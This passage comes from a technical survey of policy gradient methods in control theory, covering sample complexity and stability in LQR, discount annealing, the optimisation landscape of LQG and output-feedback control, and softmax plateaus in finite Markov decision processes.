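| Song and colleagues | Gaussian disturbances, average cost | one dataset, reused | 1/ε transitions | data grow with powers of log(1/δ) for failure probability δ |
| Li and Xie | random start state, no disturbances | 2 rollouts of logarithmic length | 1/ε transitions | data grow with powers of log(1/δ) |

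Halving ε quadruples the number of samples the one-point method needs and doubles it for the methods with rate 1/ε. Under a logarithmic rate, it adds only a fixed number of samples.

The difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε follows from the error floor of noisy gradient descent, which is proportional to αG², where α is the step size and G² bounds the mean squared length of the gradient estimate. The smoothing radius r must shrink like √ε to keep the smoothing bias small enough. The one-point estimate then has G² of order 1/ε, so α must be of order ε² and the run takes about 1/ε² updates. For the two-point estimate, G² stays bounded, so α can be of order ε and the run takes about 1/ε updates.

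Malik and colleagues estimate that the original proof by Fazel and colleagues implies a bound of about 1/ε⁴, and show that a sharper analysis of the same algorithm gives 1/ε². Averaging k rollouts per update cuts the variance by a factor of k and allows a step k times as long, so the total number of rollouts stays the same. But in Malik and colleagues' simulations, the longest usable step stopped growing beyond a certain batch size because longer steps led to unstable controllers, so larger batches wasted rollouts.

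A property of LQR explains why Mohammadi and colleagues obtain a logarithmic rate when the two-point bound is 1/ε. For a single start state, the gradient is 2E_K Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ. At the best controller E_K = 0, so the gradient vanishes for every start state, not only on average. The noise of the two-point estimate therefore shrinks with the gradient as K improves. A constant step size then leaves no error floor beyond the smoothing bias, and the gap to the optimal cost shrinks exponentially. Malik and colleagues, and Li and Xie, use noise bounds that do not shrink in this way. Li and Xie leave open whether 1/ε can be improved in their setting, and this argument suggests that it can. The argument fails if random disturbances enter at every step, because individual rollouts then have nonzero gradients even at the optimum.

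### Why two short rollouts per update can suffice

An update based on two rollouts often goes in a poor direction, but Li and Xie prove that a sequence of such updates stays stable and reaches accuracy ε with high probability. Each update uses only a logarithmic number of state transitions.

Their proof averages errors across updates instead of within each one. If the errors have mean zero and a common bound, their sum over T updates is typically of order √T rather than T. Azuma's inequality makes this precise. The reasoning is at risk of being circular, because the errors have a common bound only while the controllers stay away from the stability boundary, and the proof needs that bound to show that they do.

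To avoid this circularity, Li and Xie define an imaginary copy of the run. It matches the real run until the gap to the best cost exceeds a chosen limit or an estimate is too large, and from then on they set its gap to zero. The errors in this copy are bounded by construction, so Azuma's inequality shows that the copy very probably never reaches the limit. In that case the real run is identical to the copy, so it is stable too. The step sizes decrease like 1/(N + t), with N large enough to keep the first steps short. This argument alone gives a gap of order 1/√T. The rate improves to 1/T because an error affects the cost in proportion to the gradient, which shrinks as the gap closes.

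A high-probability guarantee matters more here than in most optimisation problems, because even a one-in-a-million chance of ending with a destabilising controller makes a run's expected cost infinite. Li and Xie point out that earlier proofs of convergence in expectation assumed stability throughout training. Malik and colleagues do guarantee stability, but only with a constant probability of at least 3/4. In a simulator, the user can make ten independent runs, test the final controllers and keep the best. The probability that all ten fail is at most (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. On a physical machine, however, every failed run may cause damage. In Li and Xie's analysis, reducing the allowed failure probability of a run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million less than triples the number of updates.

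The guarantee's bound on the number of updates can be very loose, and its step sizes depend on smoothness and gradient-domination constants that no one can calculate without a model. For the one-state example started at k = 0.1, even the most favourable constants give a bound of more than 10¹⁷ updates to cut the gap to 1 per cent. The two-point method with r = 0.01 and a step size of 0.001 needs about 140, because its gradient estimate is almost exact with one gain and a start state of ±1.

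### Starting without a stabilising controller

The assumption hardest to justify in all these results is that a stabilising initial controller is available. If the system is stable without control, applying no control satisfies the assumption. For an unstable system with unknown equations, finding such a controller may be most of the difficulty, and Fazel and colleagues left open whether policy gradients could do it. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) showed that they can, using a method called discount annealing.

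Multiplying the cost at time t by γᵗ has the same effect as replacing A and B by √γA and √γB. A small discount factor therefore makes an unstable system behave like a stable one. Consider xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ with Q = R = 1. If the controller does nothing (k = 0), the state doubles at every step and the discounted cost is the sum of (4γ)ᵗ. This sum is finite only for γ below 0.25, so training can start from k = 0 if γ is in that range.

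One discounted problem is not enough. For every γ below 0.25, the best gain is below 0.79, and the undiscounted state still grows by more than 21 per cent per step. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this is a general difficulty: for a two-state system with A = diag(0, 2) and any γ at which doing nothing has finite cost, some controllable choice of B makes the discounted optimum unstable. Their method therefore alternates between descent and raising γ. In the example, it can run as follows:

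1. At γ = 0.2, descend from k = 0 to the best gain, 0.618. The state still grows by a factor of 1.38 per step, and the discounted cost is 2.24.
2. Keep this gain and raise γ until the cost is between 2.5 and 8 times as high. At γ = 0.45 it is 9.8.
3. Descend again, to k = 1.213. The state now shrinks by a factor of 0.79 per step, so this gain stabilises the original system.
4. Set γ = 1, where the cost of this gain is 6.5, and descend to the best gain, 1.618.

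The method works because a nearly optimal controller for one discount factor always has some stability margin, so the factor can be increased slightly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that γ reaches 1 after at most 64 tr(P*)⁴ log(1/γ₀) rounds, where P* is P_K for the best undiscounted controller and γ₀ is the initial discount factor. This bound is about 33,000 rounds for the example above, which took three descents. The number of gradient and cost estimates needed in each round is polynomial in the properties of the system.

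The method also applies to smooth nonlinear systems, but the proof guarantees stability only near the target state. Discounting the cost no longer has the same effect as damping the system, so the simulator has to multiply each new state by √γ, which a physical machine cannot do. Perdomo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. It needed at most nine rounds in each of 20 trials. When they trained from start states at distance 0.7 from the upright position, the controller recovered from every start within a distance of about 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the optimal LQR controller of the linearised system. When they raised the training distance to about 0.75, some runs diverged. They computed each gradient by automatic differentiation through the simulator, using 5,000 rollouts, so the experiment tests the annealing schedule but not the model-free gradient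 estimate.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, extend the approach to controllers that see only some measurements y = Cx and apply u = −Ky. This problem generally lacks gradient domination, and the stabilising controllers may form separate pieces. The algorithm therefore does not try to reach the optimum at each discount factor. It descends until the estimated gradient is small, then raises γ by an amount that depends on the measured cost. Finite cost at the final discount factor is enough, because the aim is stability and not optimality. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method returns a stabilising controller, under several assumptions:

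- some controller of the form u = −Ky stabilises the system
- the dynamics have no disturbances, and the random start states are bounded and cover all directions
- the user knows an upper bound on the growth rate of the uncontrolled system and on the sizes of B and C

### Resets and failures during training

All the discrete-time algorithms above assume a system that the user can restart at will, which usually means a simulator. Two-point estimates require two runs with the same start state and the same disturbances, if there are any. A simulator can repeat the disturbances by reusing its random seed. The method of Song and colleagues needs no long rollouts, but it draws states and actions from normal distributions, so the user must be able to put the system into any state.

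The methods differ in how they handle the risk of instability during training. The methods of Fazel and colleagues and of Malik and colleagues allow a run to become unstable with some probability. Discount annealing runs unstable controllers on purpose. In the example above, a 20-step rollout with k = 0 multiplies the state by about a million. Both approaches are acceptable only where failure is harmless. The method of Li and Xie can make the probability of instability as small as the user likes, even for the perturbed controllers, because the radius r is below the safe distance. The method of Song and colleagues never runs a learned controller while collecting data, and the single transitions it collects cannot diverge. None of these methods is enough to keep a physical system safe during training, which also requires limits on states and forces.

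### The case for estimating a model first

The alternative is to estimate A and B from data and solve the Riccati equation. Without disturbances, this is hard to improve on. If the system has n state variables and m action variables, n + m transitions with linearly independent state-action pairs determine A and B exactly. For xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ, two transitions are enough: from x = 1, the action u = 0 leads to x = 2, and u = 1 leads to x = 3. The Riccati equation then gives k = 1.618, with no initial stabilising controller and no annealing. Li and Xie acknowledge that a constant number of interactions identifies the system in their setting, whereas their bound on the number of interactions grows like 1/ε.

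With disturbances, the estimated model is never exact and the comparison is closer. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) uses asymptotic analysis to argue that model-based methods need fewer samples. In the upper bounds that Malik and colleagues compare, model-based methods need about 1/ε trajectories, which is fewer than the one-point method and matches the two-point method, but the number grows with n + m for model-based methods and with nm for the two-point method. The comparison is loose, because a model-based method observes every state, while the methods of Malik and colleagues receive only one total cost per rollout. They accept that anyone who can record the states should prefer a model.

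Li and Xie reply that a model-based method must collect a large batch of data before its first improvement, whereas updates that each need little data improve the controller from the start. This matters if the controller is in use while it learns, but much less in a simulator, where only the final controller counts.

Song and colleagues gave several Gauss-Newton variants the same 100 transitions from a system with three states and three actions, and the variant that first estimated A and B converged most slowly. But every variant took small steps of fixed size, which are unnecessary once A and B have been estimated. Their model-free regression also has 21 unknowns for each K, compared with 18 for A and B together, and requires the user to know the covariance of the disturbances.

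A stronger argument for model-free search is that real systems are not linear. The cart-pole controller of Perdomo and colleagues recovered from a wider range of start states than the optimal controller for the linearised equations, probably because it was trained directly on the nonlinear dynamics. A controller designed from a more accurate, nonlinear model might do as well.

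## Linear control from partial observations

LQR assumes that the controller observes the whole state. Most machines have fewer sensors than state variables, and the sensors are noisy. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (LQG) accounts for both. Its landscape lacks gradient domination and can contain many suboptimal stationary points, so the convergence proofs for LQR do not apply. None of these points is a spurious local optimum if the controller has enough memory, though nobody proved this until 2026. With less memory, spurious local optima occur.

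### A controller with memory

In continuous time, the system is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w, y = Cx + v,

where y is the measurement, and w and v are independent white Gaussian noises with intensities W and V. The cost is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, written J from here on because C is now the measurement matrix.

A single measurement does not determine the state, so a good controller has to combine many of them. It does so through an internal memory ξ:

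dξ/dt = A_Kξ + B_Ky, u = C_Kξ.

A_K describes how the memory ξ evolves without new measurements, B_K how measurements change it, and C_K how it determines the action. The entries of these three matrices are the policy's parameters. The controller's order is the number of entries in ξ. A full-order controller has order n, the number of state variables in the system.

An engineer who knows A, B and C can solve two Riccati equations. One gives the LQR gain K. The other gives the gain L of the Kalman filter, which estimates the state from past measurements. The best controller applies the LQR gain to the estimate:

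dξ/dt = (A − BK − LC)ξ + Ly, u = −Kξ.

The optimal controller has order n, and no controller of higher order does better. A policy gradient method searches directly over the controller matrices (A_K, B_K, C_K) and can work from measured costs alone.

A controller is controllable if measurements can move its memory in every direction, and observable if a change to its memory in any direction affects the actions. A controller with both properties is called minimal, whether or not it minimises the cost, because no controller with a smaller memory behaves in the same way.

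### How symmetry creates stationary points

The coordinates of the controller's memory ξ are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix T, the controller (TA_KT⁻¹, TB_K, C_KT⁻¹) stores Tξ instead of ξ and takes the same actions, so it has the same cost. If the best controller is minimal, it therefore belongs to an n²-dimensional family of equally good parameter settings, whereas LQR has a single optimal K.

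Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, show that this symmetry also creates stationary points that are not optimal. Their smallest example has one state, with A = −1 and all other constants equal to 1. The controller has three parameters, a = A_K, b = B_K and c = C_K. Reversing the sign of the memory turns (a, b, c) into (a, −b, −c) without changing the cost. At b = c = 0, the slope in b must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero, and so is the slope in c. The slope in a is zero because a disconnected memory has no effect. Every setting (a, 0, 0) with a < 0 is thus a stationary point. These controllers do nothing and cost 0.5, while the best controller costs about 0.485. Nearby,

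J ≈ 1/2 + bc/(2(1 − a)),

which is a saddle. The cost falls if b and c have opposite signs and rises if they have the same sign.

The same construction works in general. Adding memory states that decay to zero and are connected to nothing else turns a stationary point among lower-order controllers into a stationary point among larger controllers, with the same cost. The decay rates are arbitrary, so one suboptimal stationary point of low order produces a continuum of them at full order.

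### At most two pieces, and a test for optimality

Zheng and colleagues prove that the set of stabilising full-order controllers has at most two separate pieces. If A = 1 in the one-state example, a controller stabilises the system exactly when a < −1 and bc < a. The product bc is then negative, so b cannot be zero, and no path of stabilising controllers leads from b > 0 to b < 0. Reversing the sign of the memory maps each piece onto the other, so both contain the same behaviours at the same costs, and descent does not need to cross between them.

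The two pieces merge into one whenever some controller of order n − 1 also stabilises the system. Adding a disconnected, decaying state to that controller gives a controller of order n that stays the same when the sign of the new state is reversed. This reversal exchanges the two pieces, so the controller must lie in both. A system that is stable without control always has a single piece.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that every minimal stationary point of the full-order cost is globally optimal. Setting the gradient to zero gives three matrix equations. If the controller is minimal, the matrices inverted in solving them are invertible, and the equations reduce to the two Riccati equations. Each has only one positive definite solution, so all minimal stationary points are the same controller in different memory coordinates.

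If gradient descent converges to a controllable and observable (that is, minimal) controller, that controller is optimal. This test is limited in practice because a real run ends near a stationary point rather than at one, and it can be hard to tell a minimal controller from one that is nearly non-minimal. The theorem also does not show that gradient descent converges. In some problems, the best controller is non-minimal. One of the paper's examples has two states, but its best controller needs only one memory state. All full-order stationary points are then non-minimal, including the optimal ones, so the test can never confirm that a controller is optimal.

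### Why the LQR guarantees fail

Gradient domination fails at the do-nothing controllers, where the gradient is zero but the cost is 0.015 above the best. The cost also lacks the barrier that kept LQR descent away from instability, because it can stay finite as controllers approach the stability boundary. In the one-state example with A = −1, the stabilising controllers with a = 0, b = −ε and c = ε have cost (1 + 3ε² + ε⁴)/2. As ε shrinks to zero, this cost approaches 0.5, although the limiting controller lies on the stability boundary because its memory never decays.

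Sublevel sets are also unbounded. Multiplying b by 1,000 and dividing c by 1,000 leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged but can raise the curvature in the c direction by a factor of a million, so no single step size suits all equivalent versions of a controller.

Descent can be extremely slow even close to the optimum. *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) computes the curvature at the optimum for a two-state system that John Doyle published in 1978 to show how fragile LQG optima can be. Four of the eight curvatures are zero because of the symmetry, and the others range from 6.36 to 811,110. If the largest curvature sets the step size, descent near the optimum can need about 300,000 steps to cut the remaining gap to 1 per cent.

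Some LQG saddles are harder to escape than ordinary ones because they have zero curvature in every direction. In a two-state example that is stable without control, this happens at the do-nothing controller whose two memory states both decay at rate 0.5. At an ordinary saddle, some direction has negative curvature, and a small displacement along it grows by a constant factor per step. If the cost changes only at third order, the growth rate of a displacement is proportional to the displacement itself. Escape then takes about 100 times longer from a starting point 100 times closer to the saddle, whereas at an ordinary saddle starting that much closer adds only a fixed number of steps.

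The 2022 paper's remedy is to change the memory's decay rates. When the gradient is nearly zero, the algorithm stops if the controller is close to minimal. Otherwise it replaces the redundant memory states with disconnected ones that have a random decay rate, adds a little noise to all parameters, and continues. Changing one decay rate in the example from 0.5 to 0.1 gives curvatures of +0.056 and −0.056 in two directions, so descent can escape along the direction of negative curvature. Starting near this saddle, the full method escaped faster than plain descent and than versions with only one of the two perturbations. Zheng and colleagues prove that the random decay rate works if a certain transfer function, computed from the system and the controller, is not identically zero. They could not rule out that it is identically zero at some suboptimal controllers, and they left the convergence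 analysis open.

### Hidden convexity

Many of these results hold because a suitable change of variables makes the control problem convex. LQR shows how this constrains the original landscape. The change of variables is K = YP⁻¹, as in the proof that the stabilising controllers form a connected set. Some convex function of (Y, P) is always at least the cost of the controller YP⁻¹, and equals it for the right choice of P.

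Suppose that K costs more than the best controller K*. Choose pairs (Y, P) for which the convex function gives the exact costs of K and K*, and move along the straight line from one pair to the other. The corresponding controllers K(t) follow a curve from K to K*, and convexity gives

J(K(t)) ≤ (1 − t)J(K) + tJ(K*).

The two sides are equal at t = 0, so the cost initially falls along the curve at a rate of at least J(K) − J(K*). The gradient at K therefore cannot be zero. Wherever the curve's initial speed is bounded, the weak form of gradient domination also follows, with that speed as the constant.

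A similar but more complicated change of variables for LQG has been known since the 1990s. It includes an extra invertible matrix that fixes the coordinates of the controller's memory. The set of invertible matrices has two connected pieces, one with positive determinant and one with negative, so the set of stabilising controllers has at most two.

From 2023 on, Yang Zheng, Chih-Fan Pai and Yujie Tang developed this idea into a general framework called extended convex lifting, which adds variables for the symmetry to the convex problem and also covers some robust control problems, such as H-infinity control. A lift of a controller is a point of the convex problem that maps back to that controller. A stationary controller is globally optimal if it has a lift whose cost exactly equals its own. Every stabilising controller has lifts with costs arbitrarily close to its own, but for some controllers,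 called degenerate, the extra matrix stops being invertible in the limit and no exact lift exists. The do-nothing saddles must be degenerate, since they are stationary and suboptimal. Extended convex lifting could not determine whether a degenerate controller can also be a spurious local minimum.

### No spurious local minima at full order

Zheng and Tang (2026), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, prove that every local minimum of the full-order cost is globally optimal. Whether this was true had been an open question since they worked on the 2021 paper. They report that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, found the initial proof in July 2026, and that they then checked and substantially rewrote it.

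The 2021 theorem already covers minimal controllers, which leaves local minima with a redundant memory state. The proof for these has four steps.

The first step is to isolate a disconnected state. Suitable memory coordinates separate the redundant states from the rest. Rescaling then weakens their remaining connections as far as desired without changing the cost. In the limit, at least one state is disconnected from everything else and decays at some rate −λ, with λ < 0. The original controller was a local minimum, so the cost has no direction of negative curvature at the limit. The same holds for all nearby values of λ, because changing λ slightly does not affect the cost.

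**Step 2: read the curvature.** Connect the disconnected state weakly to the rest of the controller. Let the vector g describe what flows into it from the measurements and the other memory states, and let h describe what flows out to the actions and the other memory states. If either vector is zero, the state has no effect. The lowest-order change in cost therefore involves a product of the two:

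change in J ≈ 2hᵀR_K(−λ)g.

Here R_K(s) is a matrix of transfer functions (ratios of polynomials in s) computed from the system and the rest of the controller. For the do-nothing controller in the one-state example, R_K(s) = 1/(4(s + 1)), and the formula gives the earlier term bc/(2(1 − λ)).

**Step 3.** Replacing h by −h reverses the sign of the change, so if the curvature is never negative, it must be zero for all g and h. Therefore R_K(−λ) = 0 for every λ in an interval. Since R_K is a ratio of polynomials, it must then be zero everywhere.

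Under the frequency-domain test, a controller K is globally optimal if and only if R_K is identically zero. Zheng and Tang prove this with the Youla parameterisation, which describes every stabilising controller, of any order, as K combined with a stable linear filter. The zero filter gives K itself. The cost is a convex quadratic function of the filter, so K is globally optimal exactly when the derivative at the zero filter is zero. That derivative is zero exactly when R_K is identically zero. Zheng and Tang credit Haoran Li and colleagues (2025) with an earlier version of the test, limited to controllers of sufficiently high order.

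The proof does not depend on the controller's order, so a local minimum with a redundant memory state achieves the lowest cost possible for a controller of any order. The test also resolves the doubt left in 2022. At every suboptimal controller, R_K is a ratio of polynomials that is nonzero somewhere, so it vanishes at only finitely many points. Giving a disconnected state a random decay rate therefore produces a direction of negative curvature with probability 1.

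The theorem does not give a convergence rate. The curvature at a saddle can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the one-state example it is proportional to 1/(1 − a), so escape takes about 50 times longer at a = −100 than at a = −1. The theorem also does not rule out runs that drift towards the stability boundary or whose parameters grow without limit. Zheng and Tang leave search algorithms based on added memory states to future work.

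### Controllers with too little memory

Zheng and Tang show that the full-order condition matters with two examples of two-state systems whose controllers have only one memory state. In both, A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so the uncontrolled system oscillates without decay. The controller measures the first state variable, and Q, R, W and V are identity matrices or 1.

In the first example, the action drives only the first state variable. With a = A_K and β = B_KC_K, a controller stabilises the system when a and β are both negative, and its cost is

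J = (4a² + 4 + 5β² − β³)/(2aβ).

For fixed β, the best a satisfies 4a² = 4 + 5β² − β³. Substituting this value gives J² = 4(4/β² + 5 − β), which is smallest at β = −2. The best first-order controller therefore has a = −2√2 and J = 4√2, or about 5.66. The full-order optimum has J of about 5.60, so the first-order controller's smaller memory raises J by only about 1 per cent.

In the second example, the action drives both state variables equally. The stabilising first-order controllers now fall into two regions, one with a < −1 and β < 0, the other with −1 < a < 0 and 0 < β < −a. The sign of the memory splits each region in two, making four pieces. The cost tends to infinity at the edge of each region, so each has its own minimum. The first region's minimum is at a ≈ −7.22 and β ≈ −4.10, and the second's is at a ≈ −0.30 and β ≈ 0.22.

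| Controller | Cost, action drives one state variable | Cost, action drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Best with one memory state | 5.66 | 7.44 |
| Spurious local minimum with one memory state | none | 17.97 |
| Best with two memory states | 5.60 | 6.03 |

The full-order optimum, 6.03, comes from solving the two Riccati equations. A run that starts in the wrong region ends at a cost nearly three times that value. Every controller in this example is minimal, so minimality guarantees optimality only at full order.

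Zheng and Tang turn the local minimum into a saddle by adding one memory state to the controller with cost 17.97. The new state is initially disconnected and has λ = −1. Let η be the strength of the connection from the measurement to the new state, and ζ the strength of the connection from the new state to the action. The cost rises along ζ = η and falls along ζ = −η. For the controller with cost 5.66, the same addition creates a descent direction along ζ = η. In both cases, they find negative curvature for every λ they tried, from −10 to −0.01. The extra state also joins the separate regions, because a first-order stabilising controller exists and the full-order set is therefore connected.

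An engineer who does not know n can check a stalled search in the same way, by appending a disconnected state with a random decay rate and perturbing its connections to see whether the cost can fall. The fall may be hard to detect if costs are measured from noisy runs. In the one-state example with λ = −1, connections of strength 0.1 change the cost by only 0.0025, or half a per cent.

### Static and decentralised controllers

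The memoryless controllers u = −Ky are called static output-feedback controllers. With one input and one output, K is a single number k, and the stabilising gains form at most ⌈n/2⌉ intervals. Stability can change only at a gain that puts an eigenvalue on the imaginary axis, and in general there are at most n such gains, which divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals. Stable and unstable intervals alternate, and the two outermost intervals cannot both be stable, because a system that is stable at very large gains of one sign is unstable at very large gains of the other.

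Three states are enough for two separate intervals. Suppose that a position x obeys x‴ = 2x + u, where primes denote time derivatives, and that the sensor measures y = x″ + x′ + 3x. Under u = −ky, the characteristic polynomial is

s³ + ks² + ks + 3k − 2.

By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, a standard stability test, the system is stable if k > 2/3 and k² > 3k − 2. The second condition is (k − 1)(k − 2) > 0, so the stabilising gains are those between 2/3 and 1 and those above 2. Let the cost be the integral of x² + u², starting from x = x′ = 0 and x″ = 1. The minimum cost is about 22.6 in the lower interval, at k ≈ 0.80, and about 3.5 in the upper interval, at k ≈ 4.2. Gradient descent from k = 0.9 ends at the worse minimum, even with exact gradients.

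In decentralised control, several controllers act on one system and each sees only some of the measurements. The number of pieces in the stabilising set can then grow exponentially with the number of controllers. For example, if ten independent copies of the three-state system each have their own sensor and gain, the set has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, because each gain can be in either of its two intervals. Only one piece contains the best controller, and the total cost at the local minima ranges from about 35 to 226.

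Independent copies are an artificial case because an engineer could tune each gain separately, which is not possible when the parts of a system interact. Han Feng and Javad Lavaei showed in 2019 that the stabilising set of a decentralised problem with n states can have at least as many pieces as the nth Fibonacci number. For n = 30 that is 832,040, too many for any local method to search one by one. Even within a single piece, descent may stop at a suboptimal stationary point, as it can for the sparse LQR controllers discussed earlier. Zheng and Tang list distributed control among the problems where they do not know whether added memory has a similar effect.

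### Replacing memory by a record of inputs and outputs

Another approach avoids the saddles by changing the parameters. In discrete time, the Kalman filter updates its estimate x̂ by

x̂ₜ₊₁ = (A − LC)x̂ₜ + Buₜ + Lyₜ.

Applying this equation p times expresses the current estimate in terms of the last p inputs and outputs:

x̂ₜ = Σⱼ (A − LC)ʲ⁻¹(Buₜ₋ⱼ + Lyₜ₋ⱼ) + (A − LC)ᵖx̂ₜ₋ₚ, with j running from 1 to p.

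Because A − LC is stable, the last term is negligible when p is large. The best action is then almost a fixed linear function of the vector zₜ, which lists the last p inputs and outputs. A policy gradient method can therefore use the policy uₜ = −Kzₜ and learn the matrix K directly. Since zₜ consists of recorded data, its coordinates are fixed, and the symmetry that produced the LQG saddles disappears.

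If zₜ determined the state exactly, the problem would be an LQR with zₜ as its observed state. Kasra Fallah, Leonardo Toso and James Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, use this connection to recover gradient domination and an approximate form of smoothness. They prove that policy gradients converge globally and that the controllers remain stabilising throughout, both with a known model and with gradients estimated from data. The results require a stabilising initial controller and a sufficiently long history. An LQR-type argument also requires the data to vary in every direction of zₜ, because its constant contains the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

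Using a finite history introduces a truncation error, which shrinks exponentially with p at a rate that depends on the sensors. For xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ and yₜ = xₜ + vₜ with noise variances of 1, the best filter has A − LC ≈ 0.38, and the neglected term has a weight of 0.8 per cent after five steps. If the measurement noise has a variance of 100, A − LC rises to about 0.905, and the weight falls below 1 per cent only after 47 steps. The policy then has 94 parameters, whereas a controller with one memory state has three. Consecutive measurements of a slowly changing state are also strongly correlated, so zₜ hardly varies in some directions, and descent along them can be slow. A longer history reduces the truncation error but can make this problem worse.

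## Finite decision problems with softmax policies

Much of reinforcement learning theory concerns problems with finitely many states and actions, where a policy can be a table with one row per state. Such a table can represent every possible policy, including the best one. With exact gradients, plain policy gradient methods converge to the best policy if training runs can start in every state. However, they can take too long to be practical because the landscape has very wide plateaus.

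### The finite problem and its gradient

A finite Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 here unless stated otherwise. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and then follows π, and the advantage is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Values are at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound is also called the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter, and it equals 100 when γ = 0.99.

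The state visitation distribution gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state when start states come from a distribution μ:

d^π_μ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

A tabular softmax policy has one adjustable score θ(s, a) for each state and action, and

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b).

With J_μ(π) for the return from start distribution μ, the gradient is

∂J_μ/∂θ(s, a) = d^π_μ(s) π(a | s) A^π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

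A score therefore barely moves if its action is about as good as the policy's average, or if the policy rarely visits the state or rarely chooses the action there. Either of the last two can stall training even when the action is much better than average.

### Coverage and the mismatch coefficient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, isolate the effect of visits by using the action probabilities themselves as parameters. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the result back onto the nearest valid probabilities. The exact comparison of two policies that opened the LQR proof has a counterpart here. Let ρ be the start distribution of interest, π* a best policy and d*_ρ its visitation. Then

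J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) = Σ_s d*_ρ(s) Σ_a π*(a | s) A^π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Replace the inner sum by the largest advantage in each state, then multiply and divide by d^π_μ(s). This gives

gap ≤ max_s [d*_ρ(s)/d^π_μ(s)] × G(π), with G(π) = Σ_s d^π_μ(s) max_a A^π(s, a) / (1 − γ).

G(π) is the largest rise in J_μ that the gradient predicts for a move from π to any other policy. It is zero exactly when π is stationary. Because the start state belongs to the run, d^π_μ(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), so the ratio is at most D/(1 − γ), where

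D = max_s d*_ρ(s)/μ(s)

is the distribution mismatch coefficient. It measures how badly the training starts cover the states that a best policy visits.

This is a first-order form of gradient domination, since the gap is bounded by a slope rather than its square. If μ gives every state positive probability, D is finite and the landscape has no spurious local optima. Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound of order 1/ε² on the number of steps to accuracy ε, and Cen and Chi report a later improvement to 1/ε. Both bounds are polynomial in D, the effective horizon and the numbers of states and actions. They are poor predictors of running time, however, because with γ = 0.99 the horizon alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰ to the 1/ε bound.

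A tiny problem shows what happens without coverage. In state A the agent can stop and earn 0.5, or go on to state B, where one action earns 1 and the other nothing. Let x be the probability of going on and y the probability of the good action in B. Without discounting, the return from A is

J = 0.5 − x(0.5 − y).

At x = y = 0, no small change raises the return, because going on from A loses reward until y exceeds 0.5. This policy is a spurious local optimum, since x = y = 1 earns twice as much. If a tenth of the training runs start in B, the return always increases with y, so the agent learns the good action in B. Going on from A then becomes worthwhile.

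Poor coverage can also produce a plateau without any spurious local optimum. In Agarwal and colleagues' chain example, every run starts at one end of H + 2 states and only the far end gives a reward. One of four actions in each state moves the agent towards it. With H = 1,000 and a discount factor of H/(H + 1), the gradient and the curvature are both below 10⁻¹¹⁹ for any policy that gives this action a positive probability below 1/4 in every state, yet the return is at least 125 below the best.

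This chain has no bad local optima. A policy that ever reaches the reward must visit every state on the way, so the inequality above holds with a finite, though enormous, ratio. A policy that never reaches the reward can be improved by giving the forward action a small probability in every state. Methods that escape saddles by following negative curvature do not help, because the curvature is as small as the slope. Estimating the gradient from sampled runs makes the problem worse, because almost every run receives no reward and the estimate is then exactly zero. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore can solve the same chain with a polynomial number of samples.

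### The plateau that softmax adds

The chain does not use softmax scores. These cause a plateau of their own, even in a problem with one state, where coverage cannot fail. Take two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and let the only parameter θ be the difference between their scores. The better action has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the return is p, and its slope is p(1 − p). Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps with time equal to step size times the number of steps,

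dθ/dt = p(1 − p), so dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating from a starting probability p to one half gives the time

1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p).

This time is about 108 units for p = 0.01 and 1,013 for p = 0.001. Raising the probability from 1 to 2 per cent takes nearly half of the 108 units. The natural gradient divides the slope by the Fisher information, here p(1 − p), so θ grows at a constant rate of 1 and the time falls to ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 6.9 for p = 0.001. If p itself were the parameter, the slope would be 1 everywhere and the time would be less than 0.5. The plateau therefore comes from the way softmax turns scores into probabilities.

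The flow is equally slow near p = 1, and takes another 108 time units to move p from 0.5 to 0.99. Near the optimum, the gap δ = 1 − p follows dδ/dt ≈ −δ², so it shrinks like 1/t.

A third action can make the delay much longer. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.4. When the initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the best one after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 steps to leave the neighbourhood of the second-best action. In the swapped case, both good actions have rewards above the initial average of about 0.15, but the second-best is five times as likely as the best, so its score at first rises more than four times as fast. The policy concentrates on the second-best action,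 and the probability of the best action falls before it rises.

### How slow plain softmax can be

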